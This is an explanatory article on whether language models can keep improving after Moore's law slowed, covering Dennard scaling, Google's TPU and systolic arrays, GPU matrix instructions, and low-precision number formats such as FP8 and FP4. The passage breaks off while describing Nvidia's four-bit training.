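# Whether better chips or new architectures are needed to keep language models improving after Moore's law slowed

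## What slowed in chipmaking and why it matters for language models

A large language model is a program that predicts text by doing an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. For about forty years, chips improved mainly because manufacturers made their parts smaller, and smaller parts were faster, cheaper and used less power. Those benefits have weakened since the mid-2000s. Language models came later and have still improved quickly. One explanation is that progress now depends on chips built specifically for this kind of work and on new model designs.

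A transistor is an electrical switch. In the usual kind, a voltage on an electrode called the gate lets current flow through the silicon underneath, and a very thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors, now often billions, and the wires that connect them. A process node is one generation of chip manufacturing, named after a nominal size such as 5 nm or 3 nm. The size once described a real part of the transistor but no longer does.

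Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. It began as a claim about cost in Moore (1965), *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Putting more components on a chip spreads the fixed cost of silicon and packaging, which lowers the cost per component until defects ruin so many chips that it rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He based the projection on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*.

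The projection held up well for ten years, but even in these best years of Moore's law, smaller transistors accounted for only part of the growth in components per chip. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, a factor of about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in packing the components together. He thought cleverness could contribute perhaps another factor of four, so he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

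### Why clock speeds stopped rising

More transistors would have been of limited use if each new chip had run hotter than the last. Chips could avoid this because of Dennard scaling, the former rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so that power per unit of chip area stays constant. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) described how to shrink a transistor by dividing all its dimensions, including the thickness of the insulator, and its voltages by the same factor, and multiplying the concentration of impurities in the silicon by that factor. The electric field inside the device stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like the large one. They built devices at two sizes, a factor of five apart, and the measured currents matched once they rescaled the axes by five.

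The effect on power follows from a short formula:

P = C × V² × f

P is the power a switching transistor draws. C is its capacitance, the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. Power is proportional to the square of the voltage. A typical new node shrank lengths to about 0.7 times their previous value, which doubled the number of transistors in a given area. The table shows how one such step changes power, first with voltage falling as Dennard's recipe requires and then with voltage held constant.

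| Change over one node | Voltage falls | Voltage stuck, clock still rises | Voltage stuck, clock held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7× | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Voltage | 0.7× | 1× | 1× |
| Clock frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Power per transistor | about 0.5× | about 1× | 0.7× |
| Transistors per unit area | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Power per unit area | about 1× | about 2× | about 1.4× |

When voltage fell, designers got twice the transistors and a 40% faster clock for the same heat. With a fixed voltage, the same improvements double the heat from each square millimetre. Keeping the old clock speed reduces this increase, but the chip still runs hotter.

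Supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, but a small current still flows below it. Lowering the supply voltage without losing speed requires lowering the threshold too, which makes the leakage grow exponentially. This relationship depends on temperature and not on size, so shrinking transistors doesn't improve it. Dennard and colleagues had already reported this failure to scale in 1974, when the leakage was too small to matter much outside memory chips.

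In the 2005 paper *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues showed that supply voltage fell in step with transistor size from the mid-1990s until the 130 nm node, and then hardly fell at all. Leakage mattered a great deal by then, and it grows exponentially as threshold voltage drops. By the paper's figures, lowering the threshold by about 0.16 volts multiplies leakage by a hundred. Power per unit area had also risen about thirtyfold since the mid-1980s, contrary to the common belief that it had stayed constant, largely because designers raised clock speeds faster than the transistors themselves sped up. As a result, chips had little room left for more heat when voltage stopped falling.

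Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 as power consumption became unmanageable. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2007 and lists two limits the industry had reached by then: a supply voltage of about one volt and an insulator thickness of seven atoms, below which current leaked badly.

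Manufacturers turned to putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. That helps only when a program can split its work. If 1% of the work has to happen in sequence, 64 cores run the program less than 40 times faster, though all 64 draw power. The cores also share one limit on heat. As a result, a chip has more transistors than it can run at once without overheating, so it slows its clock and switches off idle cores. Engineers call this dark silicon (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019, *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*). *Power challenges may end the multicore era* projected that as much as half of a general-purpose processor might be dark within three process generations. The reasoning applies widely. Once power is scarcer than transistors, a circuit that does one job with little energy is worth its space even if it often sits idle.

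### Density, cost and power

People who say that Moore's law has slowed may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is of different strength.

Hennessy and Patterson compared the transistor density of Intel's processors with a doubling every two years. Intel began to fall behind that pace around 2000, and by 2018 the gap was about fifteenfold, which means density had doubled roughly every three and a half years. But these figures cover only Intel, which was having problems of its own. TSMC and Samsung, the other leading manufacturers, still said in 2019 that they were keeping pace.

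The slowdown looks worse in cost per transistor, which is closer to what Moore first wrote about. Hennessy (2019) noted in slides from September 2019, *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)*, that the fall in cost per transistor was slowing faster than the growth in density because of the expense of the factories. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* goes further, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies. It reports that density still grows exponentially if money is no object, but that density at the best available price stagnated more than a decade ago. Manufacturers do not publish the costs that would settle whether cost per transistor is falling more slowly or has stopped falling. Either way, the old pattern, in which each generation gave twice the transistors for about the same money, has weakened.

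The slowdown is clearest in power. According to Hennessy and Patterson, Dennard scaling slowed markedly in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012. Growth in single-processor performance fell from about 52% a year in its best period to about 3% a year at the end of their chart. Under Dennard scaling, buyers could get faster chips without higher energy use or higher prices. The chips that run language models have lost that benefit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that performance gains in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, parallel chips that now do much of the world's neural-network arithmetic) have generally come with increases in both.

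Some in the industry deny that Moore's law has ended. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then running Intel, said it was not. An earlier Intel chief, Brian Krzanich, had pointed to the 1975 revision, which lengthened the doubling period from one year to two, and called a change of pace a natural part of the law's history. The period could reasonably be lengthened again to three years, but that would still be a large slowdown, cutting the gain over a decade from 32-fold to tenfold. Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Intel's business rested on manufacturing chips and Nvidia's rests on designing them. The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years* reports that Huang, speaking at Stanford in 2026, credited "co-design", the joint tuning of chips, networks and software,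 with a gain of between 100,000-fold and a million-fold in ten years. That is a vendor's round number for whole systems, so it is of little use in judging any single chip.

### What a language model asks of a chip

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, usually billions of numbers, determine what it predicts. During training, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to make the correct tokens more likely.

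Running a trained model has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the user's input, and the chip can work on all the input tokens in parallel. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. Most current models are transformers, a design in which every new token draws on all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing intermediate results for the earlier tokens, the system stores those results in the KV cache and rereads them at every step.

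A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers with a fractional part. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one to multiply and one to add. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, about 2 to predict the token and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters. These estimates exclude the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

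Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Generating a 500-token answer needs 2 × 10⁹ × 500, or 10¹² FLOP. According to Asterisk, the computation available for training equals the training time multiplied by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak the software uses. That share is often low. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) cites about 20% for leading training runs. On one chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, used at 20%, the small model would take about a week to train. At peak speed, the arithmetic for the answer would take only a thousandth of a second, but in practice the answer takes far longer because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for every token.

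The identity also explains how models could improve while transistor scaling slowed. Smaller transistors raise only the peak speed, which also depends on chip design. A laboratory can also buy more chips, run them for longer or waste less of their capacity. Slower scaling makes this more expensive than it would have been, because each new generation of chips no longer cuts silicon and power costs as much as it once did.

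Neural-network arithmetic also avoids much of the trouble that multicore processors ran into, because most of it is multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of small circuits can share that work. But demand for training operations rose 10-million-fold in a decade, according to Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, in the abstract for his talk *Directions in Deep Learning Hardware*, published by the University of Illinois. Moore's law at its full pace would have supplied a 32-fold increase over the same period.

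### The rival answers

"Architecture" has two meanings in this debate. Chip architecture is how a chip's transistors are organised into units for arithmetic, memory and control. Model architecture is how a neural network is organised, for example as a transformer. A company can change either one without changing the other, so a call for "new architectures" is unclear unless it specifies which kind.

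John Hennessy and David Patterson made the best-known case for new chip architectures in their Turing Award lecture of June 2018. They argued that general-purpose processors were very unlikely to keep improving at a significant rate, and that designers should instead build processors for particular kinds of work, which they called domain-specific architectures and which are more commonly called accelerators. Their examples included GPUs and Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, a chip for neural networks. A year later Hennessy described such chips as the only path left for improving hardware, but warned that most past attempts to beat general-purpose processors had failed. The lecture also proposed a less often quoted remedy, more efficient software. Rewriting a matrix multiplication from Python into carefully tuned code made it more than 62,000 times faster on the same Intel chip. Hennessy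 and Patterson granted that this example exaggerates the usual gap, but it shows how much speed can be gained without new hardware.

In a January 2026 talk on the computing needed for human-level AI, Hennessy said that the first decade of domain-specific chips was near its end and that the easy gains were "largely harvested". He said demand for computation was growing about fourfold a year, well ahead of what GPUs could deliver. He proposed changing algorithms, models, chip architectures and manufacturing technology together, and thought that simply scaling up existing models was unlikely to reach human-level general intelligence. This goes further than the 2018 lecture, in which better chips had seemed enough, because it also requires new model designs.

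Patterson seems more hopeful about hardware. In April 2026 he and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, hosted a dinner for about twenty researchers and company leaders. They wrote an account of it with two colleagues, which SIGARCH (2026), a professional society for computer architects, republished. The group conjectured that the world would do 10,000 times more AI inference (the running of finished models) within five years. They split this into a factor of 50 from algorithms, 50 from better and more specialised systems and hardware, and 4 from more data centres, with no mention of smaller transistors. These numbers are guesses, and they concern the volume of AI work, not its quality. Still, if the easy gains in the field are mostly gone, the harder ones would probably have to be large to provide a further factor of 50 from hardware and systems. The group expected AI to make designing specialised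 chips much faster and cheaper.

Others argue that existing designs can still deliver large gains, and that buying more of them is enough for now. Few people hold this view without qualification. Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, comes closest, though he also wants software and hardware designed together and arithmetic that uses fewer bits per number. According to Together AI's summary of his views, training often uses only about a fifth of what the chips could do, and running models often uses less than a tenth. Today's models were also trained on older hardware, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to show their effect. Using the chips fully in training would give a fivefold gain, about what Moore's law used to deliver in four to five years. But no real system gets that far, and the gain comes only once.

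Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, takes the most pessimistic view. His December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argued that computing is close to physical limits and that progress in GPUs has stalled. Fu wrote a reply to such arguments, and the two debated on the podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026. Their disagreement is partly a difference in focus. Dettmers is concerned with where the limit is, and Fu with how far below it current systems run, so both could be right for several years. Models have kept improving since, which is evidence against an early limit but is little help in judging whether there is a later one. The podcast ended with developments to watch in 2026, including more varied hardware and alternatives to the transformer architecture.

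## How a specialised chip gets more arithmetic from the same transistors

An accelerator can do about ten times as much arithmetic as a general-purpose processor for the same energy, even when their transistors are equally good. The difference comes from chip architecture, including the kind of numbers the chip works on.

### Where a processor's energy goes

Mark Horowitz, the engineer cited earlier on supply voltage, also estimated how much energy individual operations on a chip use. The table follows the version in Hennessy (2019), *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

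| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit whole numbers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit whole numbers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Access the registers | 6 |
| Access the nearest cache (L1) | 10 |
| Access the L2 cache | 20 |
| Access the L3 cache | 100 |
| Control one instruction | 20–40 |
| Access off-chip memory | 1,300–2,600 |

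Registers are a small set of storage slots beside the arithmetic circuits. Caches are larger memories on the chip that keep copies of recently used data. Floating-point numbers have a fractional part and are stored so that they can be very large or very small.

To multiply two 32-bit numbers that are already in registers, a processor fetches the instruction from the L1 cache (10 picojoules, or pJ), works out what to do with it (about 30 pJ), accesses the registers (6 pJ) and multiplies (3.7 pJ). The multiplication accounts for less than 8% of the total energy, which is about 50 pJ. An 8-bit addition would account for less than 0.1%.

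Control takes so much of a processor's resources because modern processors run many instructions at once, often out of order, and guess which way a program will branch. Hennessy estimates that a processor with 60 instructions in progress has guessed about 15 branches. Even if each guess is right 99% of the time, at least one of the 15 will be wrong about one time in seven, and the processor then throws away the work that followed the wrong guess. This machinery speeds up programs whose next step is hard to predict, but it isn't needed for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), where every step is known in advance.

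Horowitz's figures are for chips made at the 45 nm node, which is now old. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) cites later figures from Google for 7 nm, where a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 1.31 pJ, about a third as much. An access to ordinary off-chip memory still takes 1,300 pJ. That is the energy of about 1,000 multiplications at 7 nm, up from about 350 at 45 nm, so smaller transistors have made unnecessary memory accesses more wasteful relative to arithmetic.

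A designer can therefore save energy by making each instruction do more arithmetic and by using each number many times once the chip has fetched it. Google's TPU does both with a systolic array.

### A systolic array, step by step

A systolic array is a grid of simple cells, each with a multiplier and an adder. On every clock cycle, each cell does one multiplication and one addition and passes its numbers to its neighbours. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described the design in the late 1970s. Mainstream chip designers then largely forgot it, according to *Architectures for the AI Era* by the Google engineer Norman Jouppi (2025).

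For example, a small piece of a neural network might have four weights, which are parameters that multiply the input, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. If it processes two inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8), the outputs for the first are 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and 3×5 + 4×6 = 39. The outputs for the second are 23 and 53.

The chip loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. Input numbers enter at the top and move down one cell per cycle, while running totals move right. The second number of each input enters one cycle after the first, so it arrives with the running total it belongs to.

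| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) | Finished outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle | none |
| 2 | 1×7 = 7 | 5 + 2×6 = 17 | 3×5 = 15 | idle | 17 |
| 3 | idle | 7 + 2×8 = 23 | 3×7 = 21 | 15 + 4×6 = 39 | 23 and 39 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 21 + 4×8 = 53 | 53 |

In the first cycle, the chip multiplies 5 by the weight 1. In the second, the 5 moves down, where it is multiplied by the weight 3, and the first product moves right to the top right cell, which adds 2×6 to it.

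A chip that fetched both numbers for each of the example's eight multiplications would make 16 reads. The array makes eight, because it reads each of the four weights and four input numbers only once. For 3×3 matrices the number of reads falls from 54 to 18, and for n×n matrices from 2n³ to 2n², so the saving grows with the size of the array. The array also never has to store a half-finished total and read it back.

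Half the slots in the table are idle because the array has to fill and drain. With a long stream of inputs, the idle share becomes negligible.

The first TPU has a 256×256 grid of cells, each with its own multiplier, for a total of 65,536. Each cell does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so at 700 million cycles a second the chip's peak is about 92 trillion operations per second. The grid reads 256 input values per cycle and uses each one in 256 multiplications. Fetching both numbers separately for every multiplier would take 131,072 reads per cycle. A single instruction can also keep the array busy for thousands of cycles, so each multiplication needs very little energy for control. According to Hennessy, the register accesses that the array avoids would use more energy than the array does. Jouppi puts the reduction in overhead per operation at more than tenfold.

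A bigger array can be slower, because real matrices rarely fit it exactly. Google's engineers modelled a 600×600 matrix from one of their programs. A 256×256 array processes it in nine pieces, which takes 18 microseconds. A 512×512 array needs only four pieces, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. On average, about 61% of the smaller array's cells hold useful weights, compared with 34% of the larger array's.

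### Google's evaluation of the first TPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to handle the speech recognition. It designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months, aiming for ten times the performance of GPUs at the same cost. The first version could only run trained networks, so Google kept buying GPUs for training.

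*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared the chip with an Intel Haswell CPU (central processing unit, a computer's general-purpose processor) and an Nvidia K80 GPU. Google was using all three in its data centres at the time.

| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU | First TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Chip area | 662 mm² | 561 mm² | under 331 mm² |
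| Design power | 145 W | 150 W | 75 W |
| Peak speed, trillion operations per second | 1.3 (floating point) | 2.8 (floating point) | 92 (8-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth | 51 GB/s | 160 GB/s | 34 GB/s |

This comparison is a useful test of chip architecture because better transistors or more silicon could not explain a win by the TPU. The TPU and the K80 came from the same generation of manufacturing, and the Haswell came from a finer one. The TPU was also the smallest of the three chips and had the slowest memory.

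The test programs were six neural networks that Google was running for its users, which represented 95% of the TPU's work in July 2016. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every output of one layer feeds every unit of the next. These made up 61% of the work, and one of them helped rank search results. Two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence one step at a time, including one from Google's translation system. The last two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which look for local patterns, as in images, including one from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The table gives the speed per chip, with the Haswell as 1.

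| Program | K80 | TPU | TPU relative to K80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Geometric mean | 1.1 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| Mean weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

Google's headline result was that the TPU ran 15 to 30 times faster than the other two chips. This corresponds to the last row, where the TPU is about 15 times as fast as the K80 and 29 times as fast as the Haswell. The speedup varied widely, and on one of the LSTMs the TPU was no faster than the K80. Google's other headline result was 30 to 80 times the performance per watt, which also uses the weighted mean and leaves out the power of the host server that each accelerator needs. With the host included, the TPU's performance per watt is 16 times the K80's and 34 times the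 Haswell's.

The TPU came out ahead even though most of its multipliers were idle most of the time, because they took so little area and energy that using about a quarter of them was enough. It averaged 21 trillion operations per second across the six programs, 23% of its peak, because four of them spent much of their time stalled while weights loaded from memory. Google estimated that giving the TPU the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled its speed.

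Some of the TPU's advantage came from a limit on response time. The developers of MLP0 wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. Chips are more efficient when they process requests in large batches, since they can reuse each weight across the batch, but larger batches take longer. To stay near the limit, the Haswell and the K80 had to use batches of 16, and reached only 42% and 37% of their best throughput. The TPU handled batches of 200 and reached 80%. It runs one task at a time, without caches or branch prediction, so it is easy to tell how long a batch will take. Going by the throughputs in the study, its lead over the K80 on this program would drop from 16.7 times to 7.7 times for work that can wait.

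### How far to trust the comparison

The most serious weakness of the comparison is that the chips did different arithmetic. The TPU multiplied 8-bit whole numbers, while the others used floating point, which takes more energy and chip area. The K80 didn't support 8-bit arithmetic. The Haswell did, but Google had converted only one program to use it, which made that program about 3.5 times faster. If all six programs had gained as much, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt over the Haswell would have dropped from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. Using fewer bits is a legitimate design choice, but the headline figures combine its benefit with that of the systolic array.

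Critics also objected to the choice of GPU. AIwire (2017) pointed out that Nvidia hadn't optimised the K80 for 8-bit or 16-bit neural-network work, and that newer GPUs were already on sale. The Next Platform's *Google Rounds Out Insight into TPU Architecture and Inference* called the choice baffling because the K80's strength was training. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2018) replied in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* that new GPUs took between five and 25 months to reach cloud data centres, so the K80 was the right match for a chip deployed in 2015. They added that a fair test against a newer GPU would need a newer TPU.

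That reply is reasonable for a company deciding what to install in 2015. Nvidia's later P40 is a better comparison for judging the chip architecture, because it could do 8-bit arithmetic. Its peak was 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts, against the TPU's 92 trillion at 75 watts. The TPU therefore had about 6.5 times the peak performance per watt, even though the P40 used a much finer 16 nm process. Google couldn't run its programs on the P40, which lacked the memory error checking that Google's data centres require, so this comparison uses specifications rather than measured speeds.

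The study also has some smaller problems. Google was evaluating its own chip, and it used power as a stand-in for cost because it would not publish prices. It switched off the K80's faster clock setting to keep the chip's operation steady, though turning that setting on for one program improved performance per watt by a factor of only 1.1. Data-centre servers are rarely fully busy, and the TPU saved little power under light load. At 10% load on one of the convolutional networks, it drew 88% of its full power, compared with 56% for the Haswell.

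A roughly tenfold energy advantage seems a safer estimate than 30 to 80 times. That is still far more than one new process node would have provided.

None of the six programs was a transformer, because Google's researchers didn't publish that architecture until 2017. A chip design made for the networks of 2015 stayed useful because transformers also spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers now make up 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs. Every TPU generation has kept the systolic array, and most rival accelerators either started with one or added one later.

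### How GPUs adopted matrix instructions

Nvidia applied the same idea while keeping its GPUs programmable. Its Volta generation of 2017 introduced tensor cores, units inside the GPU that multiply small matrices with a single instruction. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) lists a peak of 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second for Volta, compared with 21 trillion for the previous generation a year earlier, with both chips drawing 300 watts.

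The gain comes from spreading the fixed energy overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, put that overhead at 30 pJ, which covers fetching and decoding the instruction and fetching the numbers it works on. The next table compares this overhead with the energy of the arithmetic for four kinds of GPU instruction, again at 45 nm.

| Instruction | Useful arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead relative to useful energy | Overhead as a share of total energy |
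|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 2,000% | 95% |
| Four-element multiply-and-sum | 6 | 500% | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiply | 110 | 27% | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiply | 160 | 19% | 16% |

Dally's slides list overheads of 2,000% and 500% for the simpler instructions, which match the second-to-last column of the table here, and 22% and 16% for the two matrix instructions, which match the last column. The table therefore shows both measures for every row.

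With the single multiply-add, the chip uses 31.5 pJ to do 1.5 pJ of useful arithmetic, or 21 pJ for each picojoule of useful arithmetic. With the 16-bit matrix instruction, it uses about 1.3 pJ, roughly a sixteenth as much. Dally credits such complex instructions with about a 12.5-fold increase in how fast a single Nvidia chip ran neural networks between 2012 and 2024. That is close to the 16-fold reduction in energy, although speed and energy are different measures.

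These are an Nvidia executive's estimates, and they leave out idle circuits and traffic to off-chip memory, so a real GPU's total overhead is higher. By these estimates, once a GPU has matrix instructions, a rival chip that removes only the remaining instruction overhead saves a fifth of the energy or less, which is why the first TPU's lead over GPUs was hard to keep. Dally said in 2022 that "what works in an accelerator will ultimately become part of the GPU."

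### Chip area and the gain that remains

The same change shows in how designers divide up the silicon. John Hennessy of Stanford University compared a TPU with one core of Intel's Skylake, a general-purpose processor.

| Share of area | TPU | Skylake core |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 39% | 21% |
| Control | 2% | 30% |
| Memory or cache | 44% | 33% |
| Everything else | 15% | 16% |

Hennessy's January 2026 slides label the chip as the second TPU, which is probably a mistake. His September 2019 slides give the same percentages for the first TPU, excluding the connection pads around its edge, and Google's published floor plan of the first TPU also shows control taking up 2% of the area. Either way, the TPU has almost no control circuitry, while the Skylake core uses more area for control than for arithmetic.

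Removing control saves a great deal of energy, but the table also shows that reassigning area to arithmetic has a limited effect on how many multipliers fit. Arithmetic's share of the TPU's area is less than twice its share of the Skylake core's, which can't explain why the TPU has about 26 times as many multipliers as the larger K80. Most of that difference must come from the TPU's smaller multipliers, which work on numbers with fewer bits. At 45 nm, by Dally's figures, an 8-bit multiplier takes 282 square micrometres and a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes 7,700, about 27 times as much.

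Designers can't repeat the gain once control takes only 2% of the area and instruction overhead less than a quarter of the energy. Eliminating the remaining overhead would let a chip do about 1.27 times as much arithmetic for the same energy with Dally's 16-bit matrix instruction, and about 1.19 times with the 8-bit one. Either gain would be less than a tenth of what the first matrix instructions delivered.

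The fourth-generation TPU had 2.2 times the peak speed of the third. According to *TPU v4* (2023), the increase came from an 11% faster clock and twice as many multipliers, which the move from a 16 nm to a 7 nm process made possible. So once Google had the right chip architecture, this step depended mainly on better manufacturing.

In 2019 Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argued that accelerators would hit a wall, because after the first few generations most of their improvement comes from Moore's law. Jouppi and colleagues at Google reply in their 2026 review that TPUs have passed this wall, with peak performance per watt rising about 30-fold between 2017 and 2025. But that figure compares 8-bit operations on the newest chip with 16-bit operations on the oldest, and the gain is about 15-fold when 16-bit operations are counted on both. Jouppi and colleagues don't separate the contributions of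 smaller transistors, chip design and packaging. They say that the chips evolved mainly by adding more and larger components, and that denser logic allowed the arrays to grow. TPUs have clearly kept improving, but there is little sign that cutting instruction overhead is still the reason.

Designers can specialise further, and Google has announced separate chips for training and inference in its eighth generation. But specialised chips have little control circuitry left to remove, so large savings now have to come from simpler arithmetic or from moving less data to and from memory.

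## Using fewer bits per number and skipping zeros

Chips for neural networks once did most of their arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. They now use 16 or 8 bits, and increasingly 4. Numbers with fewer bits save chip area, as the first TPU's 8-bit multipliers showed, and they take less memory to store and less energy to move. They are also less accurate, so bits can be cut only until rounding errors make the language model's output too much worse.

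### How a number fits into four bits

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, the exponent sets a power of two, and the mantissa bits give a position between that power and the next. The number 2.7 is 1.35 × 2¹, so the mantissa must encode 0.35. Four formats store it as follows.

| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa | Stored value | Error | Largest value |
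|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 10000000 01011001100110011001101 | 2.70000005 | 0.000002% | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 0 10000000 0101101 | 2.703125 | 0.12% | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 0 1000 011 | 2.75 | 1.9% | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 0 10 1 | 3 | 11% | 6 |

The labels E4M3 and E2M1 give the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. BF16 covers the same range as FP32 with far fewer mantissa bits. FP16, also 16 bits, has a smaller range than BF16 but three more mantissa bits. FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

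To multiply two such numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their significands (the mantissa with a 1 in front). As in long multiplication, every digit of one significand is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the circuit's area grows roughly with the square of the significand's length. The significand has 24 bits in FP32 and 11 in FP16, so an FP32 multiplier should be about 4.8 times as large. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives areas for the two multipliers at 45 nm that differ by a factor of 4.7.

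By the same rule, an FP8 multiplier needs a quarter of the area of a BF16 one, and an FP4 multiplier a sixteenth. Whole chips gain less, partly because they still add up the products at higher precision. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the company's GB200 chips multiply matrices twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and four times as fast in FP4. On the newer GB300, FP4 is six times as fast as BF16. Memory use and data movement fall in proportion to the number of bits, so halving the bits per number lets the same memory hold twice as many numbers.

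### Sharing a scale within a block

FP4 rounds anything below 0.25 to zero, and many of the numbers in a neural network are much smaller than that. Block scaling solves this by giving each small group of neighbouring numbers a shared scale factor. The chip divides each number by the scale factor before rounding, so that the largest one lands near 6, FP4's maximum, and multiplies by it again afterwards.

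Nvidia's chips support two 4-bit formats of this kind. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 numbers, and each block's scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale in FP8, which allows values between the powers of two. It also has a second scale for the whole matrix, which the example leaves out.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.84. The ideal scale is 0.84 ÷ 6 = 0.14. NVFP4 can use 0.140625, the nearest FP8 value. The nearest MXFP4 scales are 0.125 and 0.25. With 0.125 the largest number would become 6.72, which doesn't fit, so the scale rounds up to 0.25. The table shows what happens to four numbers from the block.

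| Original | NVFP4: scaled and rounded | NVFP4: restored | MXFP4: scaled and rounded | MXFP4: restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 5.97 → 6 | 0.844 | 3.36 → 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 3.56 → 4 | 0.563 | 2 → 2 | 0.50 |
| −0.30 | −2.13 → −2 | −0.281 | −1.2 → −1 | −0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 → 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.2 → 0 | 0 |

MXFP4 happens to store 0.50 exactly, but it never uses the values 4 and 6, and it rounds the smallest number to zero. Its average error is 0.048, compared with 0.026 for NVFP4. The 8-bit scales raise storage to 4.5 bits per number for NVFP4 and 4.25 for MXFP4. The scales need little energy. On a 5 nm test chip that Dally describes, hardware for a similar scheme added 0.8% to energy use.

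### Training in eight bits and in four

Researchers judge a number format by how it affects the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. They train the same model twice, once in the short format and once in a longer one, and report the difference in loss as a percentage.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model mostly in FP8 in 2024. No earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The company first tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the difference in loss between FP8 and higher-precision training below 0.25% after about a trillion tokens, which is within the random variation between runs. DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs kept only about 14 bits when adding up FP8 products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a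 test with sums of 4,096 products. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek's software moved the running totals to FP32 circuits after every 128 products.

Four bits took more work. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, using four techniques:

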